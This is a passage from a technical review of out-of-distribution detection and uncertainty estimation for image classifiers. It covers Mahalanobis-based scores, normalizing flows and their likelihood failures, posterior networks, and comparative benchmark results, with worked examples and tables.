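An unfamiliar image that resembles the training data may differ from it in only a few feature directions, and this difference can be hard to detect amid ordinary variation in hundreds of others. Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021 to address this. They fit one more Gaussian to the features of all classes together and subtract the distance under this global Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. Variation unrelated to the classes contributes about equally to both distances and cancels.

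This can also cancel the evidence that an input is unfamiliar. In the two-class example, the global Gaussian has its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 5 along the first axis and a variance of 1 along the second. The squared distances are:

| Input | Nearest class | Global | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear 7 at (2, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| smudge at (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| shoe at (0, 8) | 68 | 64 | 4 |
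| shoe at (30, 0) | 784 | 180 | 604 |

The smudge and the first shoe get the same relative distance because the second feature does not distinguish the classes. So the relative distance brings back some of the confusion between ambiguity and unfamiliarity that the density had removed.

The relative distance still helps on average. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models on NINCO, a near-OOD set. With the plain distance, 53.8% of the OOD images passed as in-distribution at a 95% true positive rate, compared with 49.2% with the relative distance. Across five OOD sets, some of them easier, the rates were much closer, at 42.5% and 41.8%.

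### The length of the feature vector

Müller and Hein tried to explain why the Mahalanobis distance works well for some models and badly for others. On NINCO, its false-positive rate was 31.3% with a vision transformer that classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, but 58.2% with SwinV2-B, which classified 87.1% correctly.

Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class were Gaussian with many dimensions, nearly all of its vectors would have about the same length. The vision transformer's features roughly fit this. SwinV2-B's lengths vary much more, both between classes and within them, and inputs with short vectors get small distances whether they are familiar or not. Detection got worse when they shortened the vectors of OOD images and improved when they lengthened them.

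A short calculation suggests why the detector treats short feature vectors as familiar. The squared Mahalanobis distance from training images to their own class means averages exactly $d$, the number of features, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. An input whose features are all zero has a squared distance of $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ to class $c$. If that value is 400, for example, the zero vector counts as more familiar than a typical training image. Plain black images and images of a single colour often produce short feature vectors, and Mahalanobis detectors often miss them. In a set of 17 such simple tests, the detector failed 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a version of CLIP. It fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images as in-distribution.

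The fix, Mahalanobis++, is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. The false-positive rate of SwinV2-B on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the number of failed simple tests fell to zero for both networks. The false-positive rates below are averages over all 44 models:

| Score | NINCO | Five OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.9% | 52.7% |
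| Nearest neighbours | 61.5% | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 43.2% | 38.9% |

Dividing each feature vector by its length improved the plain distance for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were trained with the same recipe as the vision transformer whose features needed little correction. On NINCO, the relative distance loses its advantage once the vectors have equal length, so part of its benefit may have come from offsetting the same problem.

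Near-OOD detection remains difficult. On SSB-hard, the other near-OOD set, Mahalanobis++ with SwinV2-B accepted 62.0% of the OOD images as in-distribution. This is much lower than the plain distance's 81.4% but only slightly lower than the maximum softmax probability's 63.8%. A score based on the overall size of the logits did best, at 47.8%.

Normalizing also discards the length of each feature vector. In the two-class example, the shoe at (30, 0) and the clear 7 at (2, 0) point in the same direction, so they become identical. The results suggest that this rarely matters for current ImageNet models, but it would matter for a network whose unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones mainly in length.

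### Nearest neighbours

Scoring an input by its distance to the closest training features avoids the Gaussian assumption. This needs no covariance matrix and can fit a class of any shape, although the user has to store the training features and search them for every prediction. The nearest-neighbour scores that Müller and Hein tested also divide each feature vector by its length.

Mahalanobis++ consistently beat these scores, and even the plain Mahalanobis distance did better than the basic version when averaged over the five OOD sets, so length can't be the whole explanation. A plausible reason is that the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images hardly vary, whereas an ordinary distance treats all directions alike. An imperfect Gaussian can therefore be a better detector than a flexible method that doesn't use this information.

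### A split with the labels reversed

In November 2025, Kumar and colleagues proposed estimating both kinds of uncertainty from the features of an existing network. They reverse DDU's assignment by using the Mahalanobis distance to a single global Gaussian as the *aleatoric* estimate, arguing that blur, occlusion and noise push features away from the bulk of the data. Their epistemic estimate is a weighted sum of three measures: how little support an input has from its nearest neighbours, how few directions those neighbours vary in, and how much the features change from layer to layer.

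The global distance does not capture ambiguity between classes. In the two-class example, the smudge lies at the global mean, so it would have the lowest aleatoric uncertainty of the four inputs, and the two shoes would have the highest. The global distance makes more sense for Kumar and colleagues, who detect objects in video, where a half-hidden pedestrian is a more typical problem than a digit with two plausible labels. But a blurred image and an image of an unknown object can both lie far from the global mean, and the distance does not distinguish between them.

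Their measure of neighbour support has a problem of its own. Each neighbour at distance $r$ contributes a vector that points from the neighbour to the input, with length

$$F(r) = \frac{e^{-r/\tau}}{r^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are constants. A long total is supposed to indicate weak support. If neighbours surround the input evenly, their vectors cancel, which correctly gives a low score. But the total also vanishes when all the neighbours are far away. With $\tau = 1$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, a neighbour at distance 1 contributes 0.37, while one at distance 10 contributes less than a millionth. A shoe far from every training image would therefore seem well supported, unless the later rescaling to values between 0 and 1 reverses the order.

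On 21,324 detections from MOT17, a collection of videos for testing object tracking, the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was only 0.048. Kumar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the two are independent, but they chose the weights of the epistemic measures partly to reduce that correlation. The correlation also can't show which estimate is aleatoric and which is epistemic, since it would be the same if the names were swapped. Better evidence for the aleatoric estimate is its correlation of 0.48 with detection error on one of the videos, but an epistemic estimate should predict errors too.

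## Normalizing flows as density estimators

Fitting a Gaussian to a class's features assumes that they form a single cloud that is densest in the middle. Suppose the features of the digits lie on a ring instead. A Gaussian fitted to the ring peaks at its empty centre, so a shoe that lands there gets a higher density than every digit. A normalizing flow can fit rings, crescents and other irregular shapes, and it still gives an exact density. Researchers first tried flows as detectors on raw images, where the flows failed, and then on learned features.

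### Change of variables

A flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps each input $x$ to a vector $z$ with the same number of dimensions. The density of $z$ follows a simple base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of $x$ is then

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log density at $f(x)$, the point the input maps to. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. If $f$ doubles the length of a short interval, the same probability covers twice the length after the mapping, so the density before the mapping is twice the density after it.

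In one dimension, let $x$ be a positive number and let $f(x) = \ln x$, whose slope is $1/x$:

| $x$ | $z = \ln x$ | Density of $z$ | Stretch $1/x$ | Density of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.314 | 2 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.314 | 0.5 | 0.157 |

The flow turns a symmetric base distribution into a skewed one. The points $x = 0.5$ and $x = 2$ map to positions equally far from the centre of the bell curve, but the density of $x$ is four times as high at 0.5.

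Training adjusts $f$ to maximize the average log density of the training data. The first term pulls the data towards the centre of the Gaussian. The volume term stops $f$ from squeezing all the data into the centre, because squeezing lowers that term.

For an image with thousands of pixel values, computing a general determinant takes far too long, since the work grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. Coupling layers avoid this by splitting the input into two halves, $x_a$ and $x_b$, and changing only one of them:

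$$y_a = x_a, \qquad y_b = x_b \odot e^{s(x_a)} + t(x_a)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $s$ and $t$ are ordinary neural networks. The volume term is the sum of the outputs of $s$. Suppose the input is (1, 3), and for $x_a = 1$ the networks return $s = \ln 2$ and $t = -5$. The layer leaves the 1 unchanged and turns the 3 into 3 × 2 − 5 = 1, with a volume term of 0.69. To invert the layer, one recomputes $s$ and $t$ from the unchanged 1 and recovers (1 + 5)/2 = 3. This doesn't require inverting the networks, so they can be as complicated as the user likes. The next layer changes the other half. Real NVP and Glow, two widely used flows, consist mainly of such layers.

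### Invertible residual networks

Splitting the input suits density estimation better than classification. When Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) turned Glow into a CIFAR-10 classifier in *Invertible Residual Networks*, its error rate was 12.6%, compared with 8.0% for their residual network of similar size and structure, which was also a flow. A residual block $x + g(x)$ is invertible whenever the branch $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $c$ below 1, and the same condition limits how much the block can shrink or stretch distances.

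The inverse has no formula, but it can be computed iteratively. Given an output $y$, the method starts with the guess $x = y$ and repeatedly replaces $x$ with $y - g(x)$. If $g(x) = 0.5x$ and the output is 3, the guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, which converge to the true input of 2. Each round multiplies the error by at most $c$. Behrmann and colleagues found that the remaining errors were no longer visible after 5 to 20 rounds. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 rounds usually suffice, though its experiments mostly used 50 to 100 to keep the comparison with other networks fair.

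The volume term comes from a series. With $J$ for the matrix of slopes of $g$,

$$\log\det(I + J) = \mathrm{tr}(J) - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(J^2)}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(J^3)}{3} - \dots$$

The series converges because $c$ is below 1. In the example, where $J = 0.5$, the first five terms sum to 0.407, and the exact value is $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$. For large networks, we can estimate each trace using random vectors, without constructing $J$ in full.

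Requiring invertibility reduces accuracy only a little. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 6.69% without the constraint to 6.78% when each layer's norm was capped at 0.9, and to 8.71% with a cap of 0.5. As density models, these networks did about as well as Real NVP and slightly worse than Glow. Computing time increased more substantially. Spectral normalization raised the time for a training step from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, and estimating the volume term with five terms of the series made the computation take about four times as long.

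Postels and colleagues note that such a network keeps all the information in the input and respects distances. The theorem of Smith and colleagues doesn't apply to it, since it never reduces the number of dimensions. When it shrinks an image, it moves the extra pixels into additional channels. The distance guarantee is weak in practice, though. The CIFAR-10 network had 54 blocks, and if all three layers in a branch have a norm of 0.9, the branch constant can reach 0.73. Over 54 blocks, the distance between two outputs is then only guaranteed to be at least about $10^{-31}$ times the distance between the inputs.

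### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

An exact density over images looks like everything a detector could want. Train a flow on digits, and a shoe should get a low density, with no classifier and no feature collapse to worry about. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow and found the opposite. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood:

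| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Digits | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Histograms showed that nearly all the house-number images had shifted to higher likelihoods, so a few outliers can't explain the average. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

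The failure appeared throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it, and averaging five separately trained flows left it almost unchanged. Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, had the same problem. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood, so the failure was not symmetric.

### Narrow data and typical sets

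Nalisnick and colleagues attribute part of the effect to pixel variance. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but the variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. They describe the house numbers as sitting inside the CIFAR-10 data. A one-dimensional example shows why lower variance raises the likelihood. Under a standard Gaussian, data with mean 0 and variance 1 have an average log density of −1.419, while data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 average −1.044 because they lie closer to the peak. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, that difference of 0.375 would add up to 1,152 nats.

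"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" derives an approximation for flows whose volume term is the same for every input. The approximation predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers than for photographs, whatever the trained weights are. It also predicts that pushing pixels towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood of any image, which happened in experiments. In ordinary Glow, the volume term changes with the input, and this term gave the house numbers their higher likelihood. Their densities under the base Gaussian alone were slightly lower than those of the photographs. The variance argument therefore explains the simplified flow well, but only partly explains ordinary Glow, where the puzzle first arose.

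A model can also assign high density to a region where its samples almost never fall. The densest point of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is its centre. A typical sample has a squared length of about 3,072, so its log density is lower than the centre's by half that, or about 1,536 nats. Yet nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, and practically none fall near it, because the volume close to the centre is so small. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, connect this to the typical set, the region where the log density is close to its average. In high dimensions, almost all the probability lies in this set, even though the densest points lie outside it.

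This explains how a flow can assign high density to images of house numbers without generating any, but not why house numbers in particular have such high densities.

### Neighbouring pixels

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) explains the failure by how coupling layers work. A common design splits the pixels like the squares of a checkerboard and changes the black pixels based on the white ones. If the layer can predict a black pixel from its white neighbours, it can subtract the prediction and leave a remainder close to zero. It can then multiply the remainder by a large factor without pushing it far from the centre of the Gaussian. The base density stays high and the volume term grows, so the flow assigns high likelihood to images whose pixels it predicts well.

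The flow has learned how neighbouring pixels relate, but very little about what an image shows. Predicting a pixel from its neighbours works for almost any image. A pixel surrounded by black is probably black, whether the image shows a shirt or the digit 7. The prediction is easiest in large patches of one colour, which are much more common in images of house numbers than in photographs of animals and trucks.

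Hiding neighbouring pixels did not fully solve the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on images of clothing, with each layer changing the top half of the image based on the bottom half, or the reverse. When given a digit, the first layer predicted the hidden half badly, as expected, but the second and third layers predicted it almost perfectly, even though the flow had never seen a digit. They could do this because the first layer had copied information about the top half into the bottom half, and the second layer then read it.

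One remedy makes information pass through three layers before it can return to where it came from, and another puts a narrow bottleneck in the networks $s$ and $t$. With either remedy, the flows gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. Flows trained on photographs of faces still gave the house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than the faces.

A flow's training objective depends only on its density at the training images. The density must integrate to one, so it can't be high everywhere, but it can still be high at unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, another exists that matches it on every training image, and so gets the same training score, but is as high as one likes at any finite set of other images. Which of these densities a flow ends up near depends on its architecture. Flows have the capacity to tell the datasets apart, since they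 can do so when trained to lower the likelihood of specific unfamiliar images.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise an objection that a better architecture would not remove, because it applies even to a perfect density model. Density is probability per unit of volume, and the unit depends on how we represent the input. In the logarithm example, 0.5 has a higher density than 1 when we measure $x$, but a lower density when we measure $\ln x$. A detector based on density would therefore reverse its ranking of which point is more unusual when we switch scales, even though both scales carry the same information.

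A suitable invertible mapping turns any strictly positive density on a convex region into a uniform one, so density no longer distinguishes one point from another. Other invertible mappings can give each point any chosen density. Even a mapping that leaves the overall distribution unchanged can swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point, provided the data have at least two dimensions.

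Their example with real coordinates is a picture made of nearly black pixels and a sprinkling of white ones. The black pixels spread evenly over 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 units of colour space, while the white ones fill a single unit. If one pixel in 1,001 is white, black and white have the same density, and no method based on density will flag the white pixels, though anyone looking at the picture would. (The paper prints the proportion as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities it reports require 1 in 1,001.)

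This argument assumes that a good detector should give the same answer in all coordinates. That principle can be disputed, because nobody gives a detector maliciously scrambled images in practice, and some coordinates suit a task better than others. Le Lan and Dinh would agree with the second point, but they object that choosing coordinates amounts to an assumption about what counts as unusual, and that people who use densities rarely state or defend this assumption. They add that the same problem applies to learned features, even those that contain only the information relevant to the task.

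### Repairs

The most direct answer to the coordinate problem is a likelihood ratio, which divides the flow's density by that of a background model representing images in general. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the factor cancels. Smooth patches of colour raise both densities, so much of their effect cancels too. Ren and colleagues proposed such a ratio in 2019 and applied similar reasoning to the Mahalanobis distance two years later. Serrà and colleagues corrected the likelihood with a score for image complexity, computed with a compression program. Le Lan and Dinh interpret the compression program as another choice of background model.

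Using a ratio requires choosing a background, which is a guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like, but the ratio at least makes that guess explicit. Le Lan and Dinh point to a parallel result that no test can beat chance at separating a known distribution from a completely unspecified one.

A typicality test flags inputs whose log density is too far from the average in either direction. For the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the log density of a single sample has a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The log density at the centre is 1,536 nats above the average, so the test rejects it. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that unfamiliar images with ordinary likelihoods will still pass. Averaging over a batch makes the test more sensitive, since the standard deviation falls to about 4 nats for 100 samples. But every image in the batch then has to come from the same source, so this doesn't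 suit a system that might receive one shoe among 99 digits.

Local-dimension measures account for the volume around an image, which density alone leaves out. They estimate the number of directions in which one can move away from the image without a sharp drop in the model's density. A plain grey image may have a very high density, but if the density stays high in only a few directions, the region around the image holds hardly any probability. A detector can therefore flag inputs that combine high density with low dimension. It would still miss an unfamiliar image whose density and dimension are both ordinary. The user also has to decide how large a drop counts as sharp.

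### Flows on learned features

If flows fail because they model pixels, they can be trained on image features instead. Kirichenko and colleagues used EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to extract 1,792 features from each image. They trained separate flows on the features of CIFAR-10, faces and house numbers, and tested each flow with the other two datasets as OOD sets. The flows trained on faces and on house numbers had AUROCs close to 1. With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers now had a lower average likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images, but the AUROC was only 0.73.

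The improvement must come mainly from what the features represent, because they still have more than half as many dimensions as the images. But 0.73 is poor next to the 0.979 that Mukhoti and colleagues reported for Gaussians on the same pair of datasets. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they trained their network on CIFAR-10 itself, while EfficientNet had learned a different set of classes. Still, the gap means that a flexible density can't make up for features that fit the task badly.

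### Posterior networks

Charpentier and colleagues built flows into a classifier in 2020. Their posterior networks output a Dirichlet distribution, as prior networks do, but compute its precision from a density. Dirichlet parameters work like label counts, but no two images have identical features, so there is nothing to count at the exact location of a new input. A posterior network multiplies the number of training examples in each class, $N_k$, by the density of the features under that class's own flow:

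$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, p(h \mid k)$$

The product works as a pseudo-count, the number of training examples of that class per unit of volume around the input. With 5,000 examples of each digit, a density of 0.02 adds 100 pseudo-counts, while a density of $10^{-12}$ adds 0.000000005. For two classes:

| Image | Density under "1" | Density under "7" | Dirichlet parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear 7 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.02 | (1, 101) |
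| smudge | 0.01 | 0.01 | (51, 51) |
| shoe | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-12}$ | (1, 1) |

The smudge gets evenly split class probabilities with high precision, and the prediction for the shoe falls back to the flat prior. Prior networks need OOD images during training to learn this behaviour. Here it happens because a density integrates to one, so the flows cannot assign high evidence everywhere. The method would still fail if feature collapse mapped OOD inputs to the same features as the training data.

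Pseudo-counts have the same coordinate problem. If the network shrinks six features by half, the density rises by a factor of $2^6 = 64$ and the same clear 7 gets 6,400 pseudo-counts. The number of features matters even more. A standard Gaussian in two dimensions has a peak density of 0.16, which gives 796 pseudo-counts for 5,000 examples. In 20 dimensions the peak is about $10^{-8}$, so even the most familiar input would get almost no evidence. So although the precision can still rank inputs, it isn't a real count of anything.

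The network and its flows train together, so the network could in principle inflate its evidence by compressing the features into a small region. According to Postels and colleagues, the training objective counteracts this by implicitly favoring flows with high entropy, which also keeps the features informative.

One flow per class is affordable for ten digits and a burden for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Natural Posterior Networks, a later design from the same group, use a single flow for the features of all classes together. A separate output layer predicts the label probabilities $p_k$, and the network divides the evidence among the classes accordingly:

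$$\alpha_k = 1 + N\, p(h)\, p_k$$

Here $N$ is the total evidence to distribute, such as the number of training examples. If the predicted probabilities agree with Bayes' rule, both formulas give the same Dirichlet. With $N = 10{,}000$ and an overall density of 0.01, the smudge gets 100 pseudo-counts, 50 for each digit. As in DDU, one density model doesn't have to provide both the familiarity and the label probabilities.

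In an independent 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, posterior networks were among the worst methods at detecting far-OOD inputs on ImageNet.

### Surjective flows

An ordinary flow has to model every feature, including hundreds that may carry little but noise. Dirmeier, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection using surjective normalizing flows*, let some layers drop dimensions. Such a layer splits its input into a part to keep and a part to drop. It transforms the kept part into $z$, then scores the dropped part $y^-$ by how well $z$ predicts it:

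$$\log p(y) = \log p(z) + \log p(y^- \mid z) + \log|\det J|$$

Here $J$ contains the partial derivatives of the transformation of the kept part. The dropped features still contribute to the density, but a simple conditional Gaussian models them, which leaves fewer features for the later layers to model.

Dirmeier and colleagues used simulated data of people moving around a city. A transformer with spectral normalization predicted each person's next location, and a surjective flow with ten layers, two of which dropped dimensions, estimated the density of the transformer's features. To create OOD data, they changed how readily the simulated people explore new places. They compared the surjective flow with an ordinary flow and with a mixture of up to 50 Gaussians.

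The familiar test data had an average negative log density of 147.5 under the mixture, 49.6 under the ordinary flow and 47.3 under the surjective one, where lower is better. To detect shifts, Dirmeier and colleagues drew 100 log densities from the training data and 100 from another dataset, and ran a t-test for a difference in means. These are the average p-values over 100 repetitions:

| Dataset compared with the training data | Gaussian mixture | Ordinary flow | Surjective flow |
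|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar test data | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Exploration probability fixed at 0.5 | 0.47 | $4 \times 10^{-11}$ | $9 \times 10^{-25}$ |

Both flows could distinguish the changed population from the original, but the mixture could not. Dirmeier and colleagues call the surjective layers crucial, which seems too strong because the ordinary flow also reached $4 \times 10^{-11}$.

With samples of 200, the flows would also typically reject data from the training distribution at the usual 5% level, since the average p-value for the familiar test set fell to 0.008 for the ordinary flow and 0.012 for the surjective one. Overfitting is the likely cause, because the ordinary flow's average negative log density was 43.3 on the training data and 49.6 on the test data, while the mixture's barely differed between the two. A user who sets a threshold for a flow should therefore use held-out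 familiar data instead of the training set. The experiment also compares whole datasets, so a p-value of $10^{-25}$ is little evidence that the flow could pick out one unusual person.

### When a flow is worth the cost

Fitting a Gaussian takes one pass through the training data and a matrix inversion, while a flow needs its own training run, a choice of architecture and enough data to avoid overfitting. Each of the surjective flow's ten layers had its own network with two hidden layers of 512 units. Ordinary flows also keep all the input's dimensions in every layer.

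A flow is worth the extra work when the features have a shape that Gaussians can't follow, like the ring. The simulated travellers' features seem to have such a shape, as the gap of about 100 nats on held-out data means that even 50 Gaussians described them badly. A flow would probably help less on ImageNet classifiers, where Mahalanobis++ beat nearest-neighbour scores, which can also follow any shape.

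Held-out likelihood is an easy way to check whether a Gaussian fits, but it can't show which detector is better. By Kirichenko and colleagues' argument, two densities can agree on all the familiar data and disagree completely about an unfamiliar input. A flow with higher held-out likelihood therefore still needs to be tested on unfamiliar inputs, preferably of several kinds.

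## What comparative tests find

Most detection results so far come from researchers who tested their own method against baselines and had more reason to tune the method than the baselines. Benchmarks that run many methods on the same data with the same kind of network are a better guide. Researchers can use them to test whether a score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones and whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things. These need separate tests because a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

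### Detection on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods in their 2026 benchmark, probly. For ImageNet, they started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned it. For CIFAR-10, they trained a smaller ResNet-18 from scratch, with CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as the far-OOD sets. They generally scored images with the epistemic measure from the paper that introduced each method. The AUROCs are averages over three runs:

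| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
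| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| DUQ | – | – | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

Two methods based on credal sets come first in every column. Both need ten networks, as the deep ensemble does. The relative-likelihood method starts each network with a strong bias towards a different class and trains it until it fits the training data about as well as an ordinary network, which makes the networks more likely to disagree on inputs unlike that data.

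The ensemble clearly beats the single network on far-OOD images but leads by only 0.006 on near-OOD images from ImageNet. Temperature scaling does slightly better than the ensemble on these near-OOD images. It divides all the logits of one network by a constant fitted to held-out familiar data, so it needs almost no extra computation. On ImageNet, training an ensemble-based method took about 25 hours, compared with three hours for a single network.

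On CIFAR-10, DDU performs as well as the ensemble while using only one network, as Mukhoti and colleagues claimed. In near-OOD detection on ImageNet, it performs far worse than the ordinary network. This is consistent with the covariance problem, since ImageNet has fewer training images per class than a ResNet-50 has features. Hofman and colleagues recommend DDU to users who need an efficient method, but by their own figures it is a poor choice for near-OOD detection on ImageNet.

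SNGP and DUQ do worse than the ordinary network in every test that includes them. DUQ has no ImageNet results here, and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* also excluded DUQ from its ImageNet tests because of memory and stability problems.

Evidential deep learning and posterior networks are among the weakest methods on ImageNet, where posterior networks barely beat chance. Natural Posterior Networks, tested only on CIFAR-10, had AUROCs of 0.256 and 0.220, which means that in about three out of four pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, they scored the unfamiliar image as more familiar. Their density model may have failed in the way Nalisnick and colleagues saw in flows trained on pixels. However, they also had by far the lowest accuracy when uncertain images were excluded, so something may have gone wrong in training.

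Using a pretrained network probably puts some methods at a disadvantage. All members of the ImageNet ensemble start from the same weights, so they differ only through randomness in fine-tuning. SNGP and DDU apply spectral normalization to a network that has already learned its features without it.

The near-OOD datasets were also not all harder than the far-OOD ones. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.849 on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset, but only 0.825 on Textures and 0.815 on iNaturalist, which are both far-OOD. SSB-hard, at 0.717, lowers the near-OOD average. NINCO's creators inspected all 5,879 images to make sure that none showed an ImageNet class. Hofman and colleagues describe iNaturalist as covering 8,142 species, and ImageNet has hundreds of animal classes. Unless they filtered the iNaturalist photographs, some show animals from ImageNet classes, which would lower every method's AUROC.

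The protocol follows OpenOOD, a public benchmark for OOD detection that includes many post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from a trained classifier. Probly does not yet include two standard ones, the energy score and the maximum logit, so it can't show whether ten networks and a credal set beat the best score from a single network. The choice of post-hoc score can matter a lot, as Müller and Hein's results on SSB-hard showed.

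### Different scores from the same networks

The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble. For each class, it finds the lowest and highest probability that any of the networks gives. It then scores the image by the gap between the highest and lowest entropy possible within those limits. Its lead over the ensemble in detection therefore comes entirely from the score.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied this effect systematically. They trained six kinds of model, including deep ensembles and dropout networks, and computed six epistemic scores from each model's predictions. Three scores treat the predictions as equally likely samples from a second-order distribution:

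- Mutual information.
- The variance of each class's probability, summed over classes.
- The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions lie from the single distribution that is closest to them overall.

The other three use only the lowest and highest probability of each class, which define a credal set:

- The entropy gap, as in the credal wrapper.
- Maximum mean imprecision, the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes.
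- The generalized Hartley measure, which averages the logarithm of the number of classes that the evidence leaves open.

Wang and colleagues trained models on photographs of ships and on CIFAR-10. The AUROCs are averages over the six kinds of model, with ten runs each:

| Score | Ships vs other ship datasets | Ships vs corrupted ships | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
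| Mutual information | 0.869 | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
| Summed variance | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Entropy gap | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.877 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.863 |
| Generalized Hartley | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.880 |

The Hartley measure does best in all four tests, but its lead over the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.013. Scores based on the same representation differ by up to 0.063, so the choice of score matters more than the choice between a distribution and a set. When Wang and colleagues instead let the models decline their most uncertain cases, the Wasserstein distance does best in their statistical tests, although its average lead over the Hartley measure is at most 0.0003. They conclude that neither representation is better for every score.

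The entropy gap does better than mutual information on CIFAR-10, as Hofman and colleagues also found, but worse on ships. One obvious weakness is that it can stay the same when epistemic uncertainty grows. With two classes, if the probability of the first lies anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the entropy ranges from 0 to 1 bit. The range is the same if the probability lies anywhere between 0 and 1, so the entropy gap is 1 bit in both cases. The Hartley measure gives 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, but it is usually computed by going through every subset of the classes. This is feasible for ten classes, which have 1,024 subsets, but not for ImageNet's thousand.

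Hofman and colleagues also tested the Brier and zero-one versions of the epistemic measure against mutual information on ImageNet. Mutual information was almost always best. For SNGP on NINCO, the AUROC was 0.822 with mutual information, 0.531 with the Brier version and 0.520 with the zero-one version. The last two are close to chance (0.5), so a test using only the Brier version would suggest that SNGP cannot detect these images. On CIFAR-10, SNGP's Brier and mutual-information scores were nearly equal. The number of classes may explain the difference, because disagreement about classes with small probabilities has little effect on squared errors, and ImageNet has many more of these classes.

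### Whether the two estimates differ

The largest test of separation is *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which covers nineteen methods and thirteen tasks. The researchers trained each method on ImageNet for 50 epochs from a pretrained ResNet-50, tuned its settings, and repeated the best version with five seeds. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy split gives both an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate for each image. If the two estimates measured different things, they should rank the images rather differently.

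On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Another way of splitting the uncertainty, based on Bregman divergences, gave similar results. Artificially adding epistemic uncertainty to the data did not lower the correlations much.

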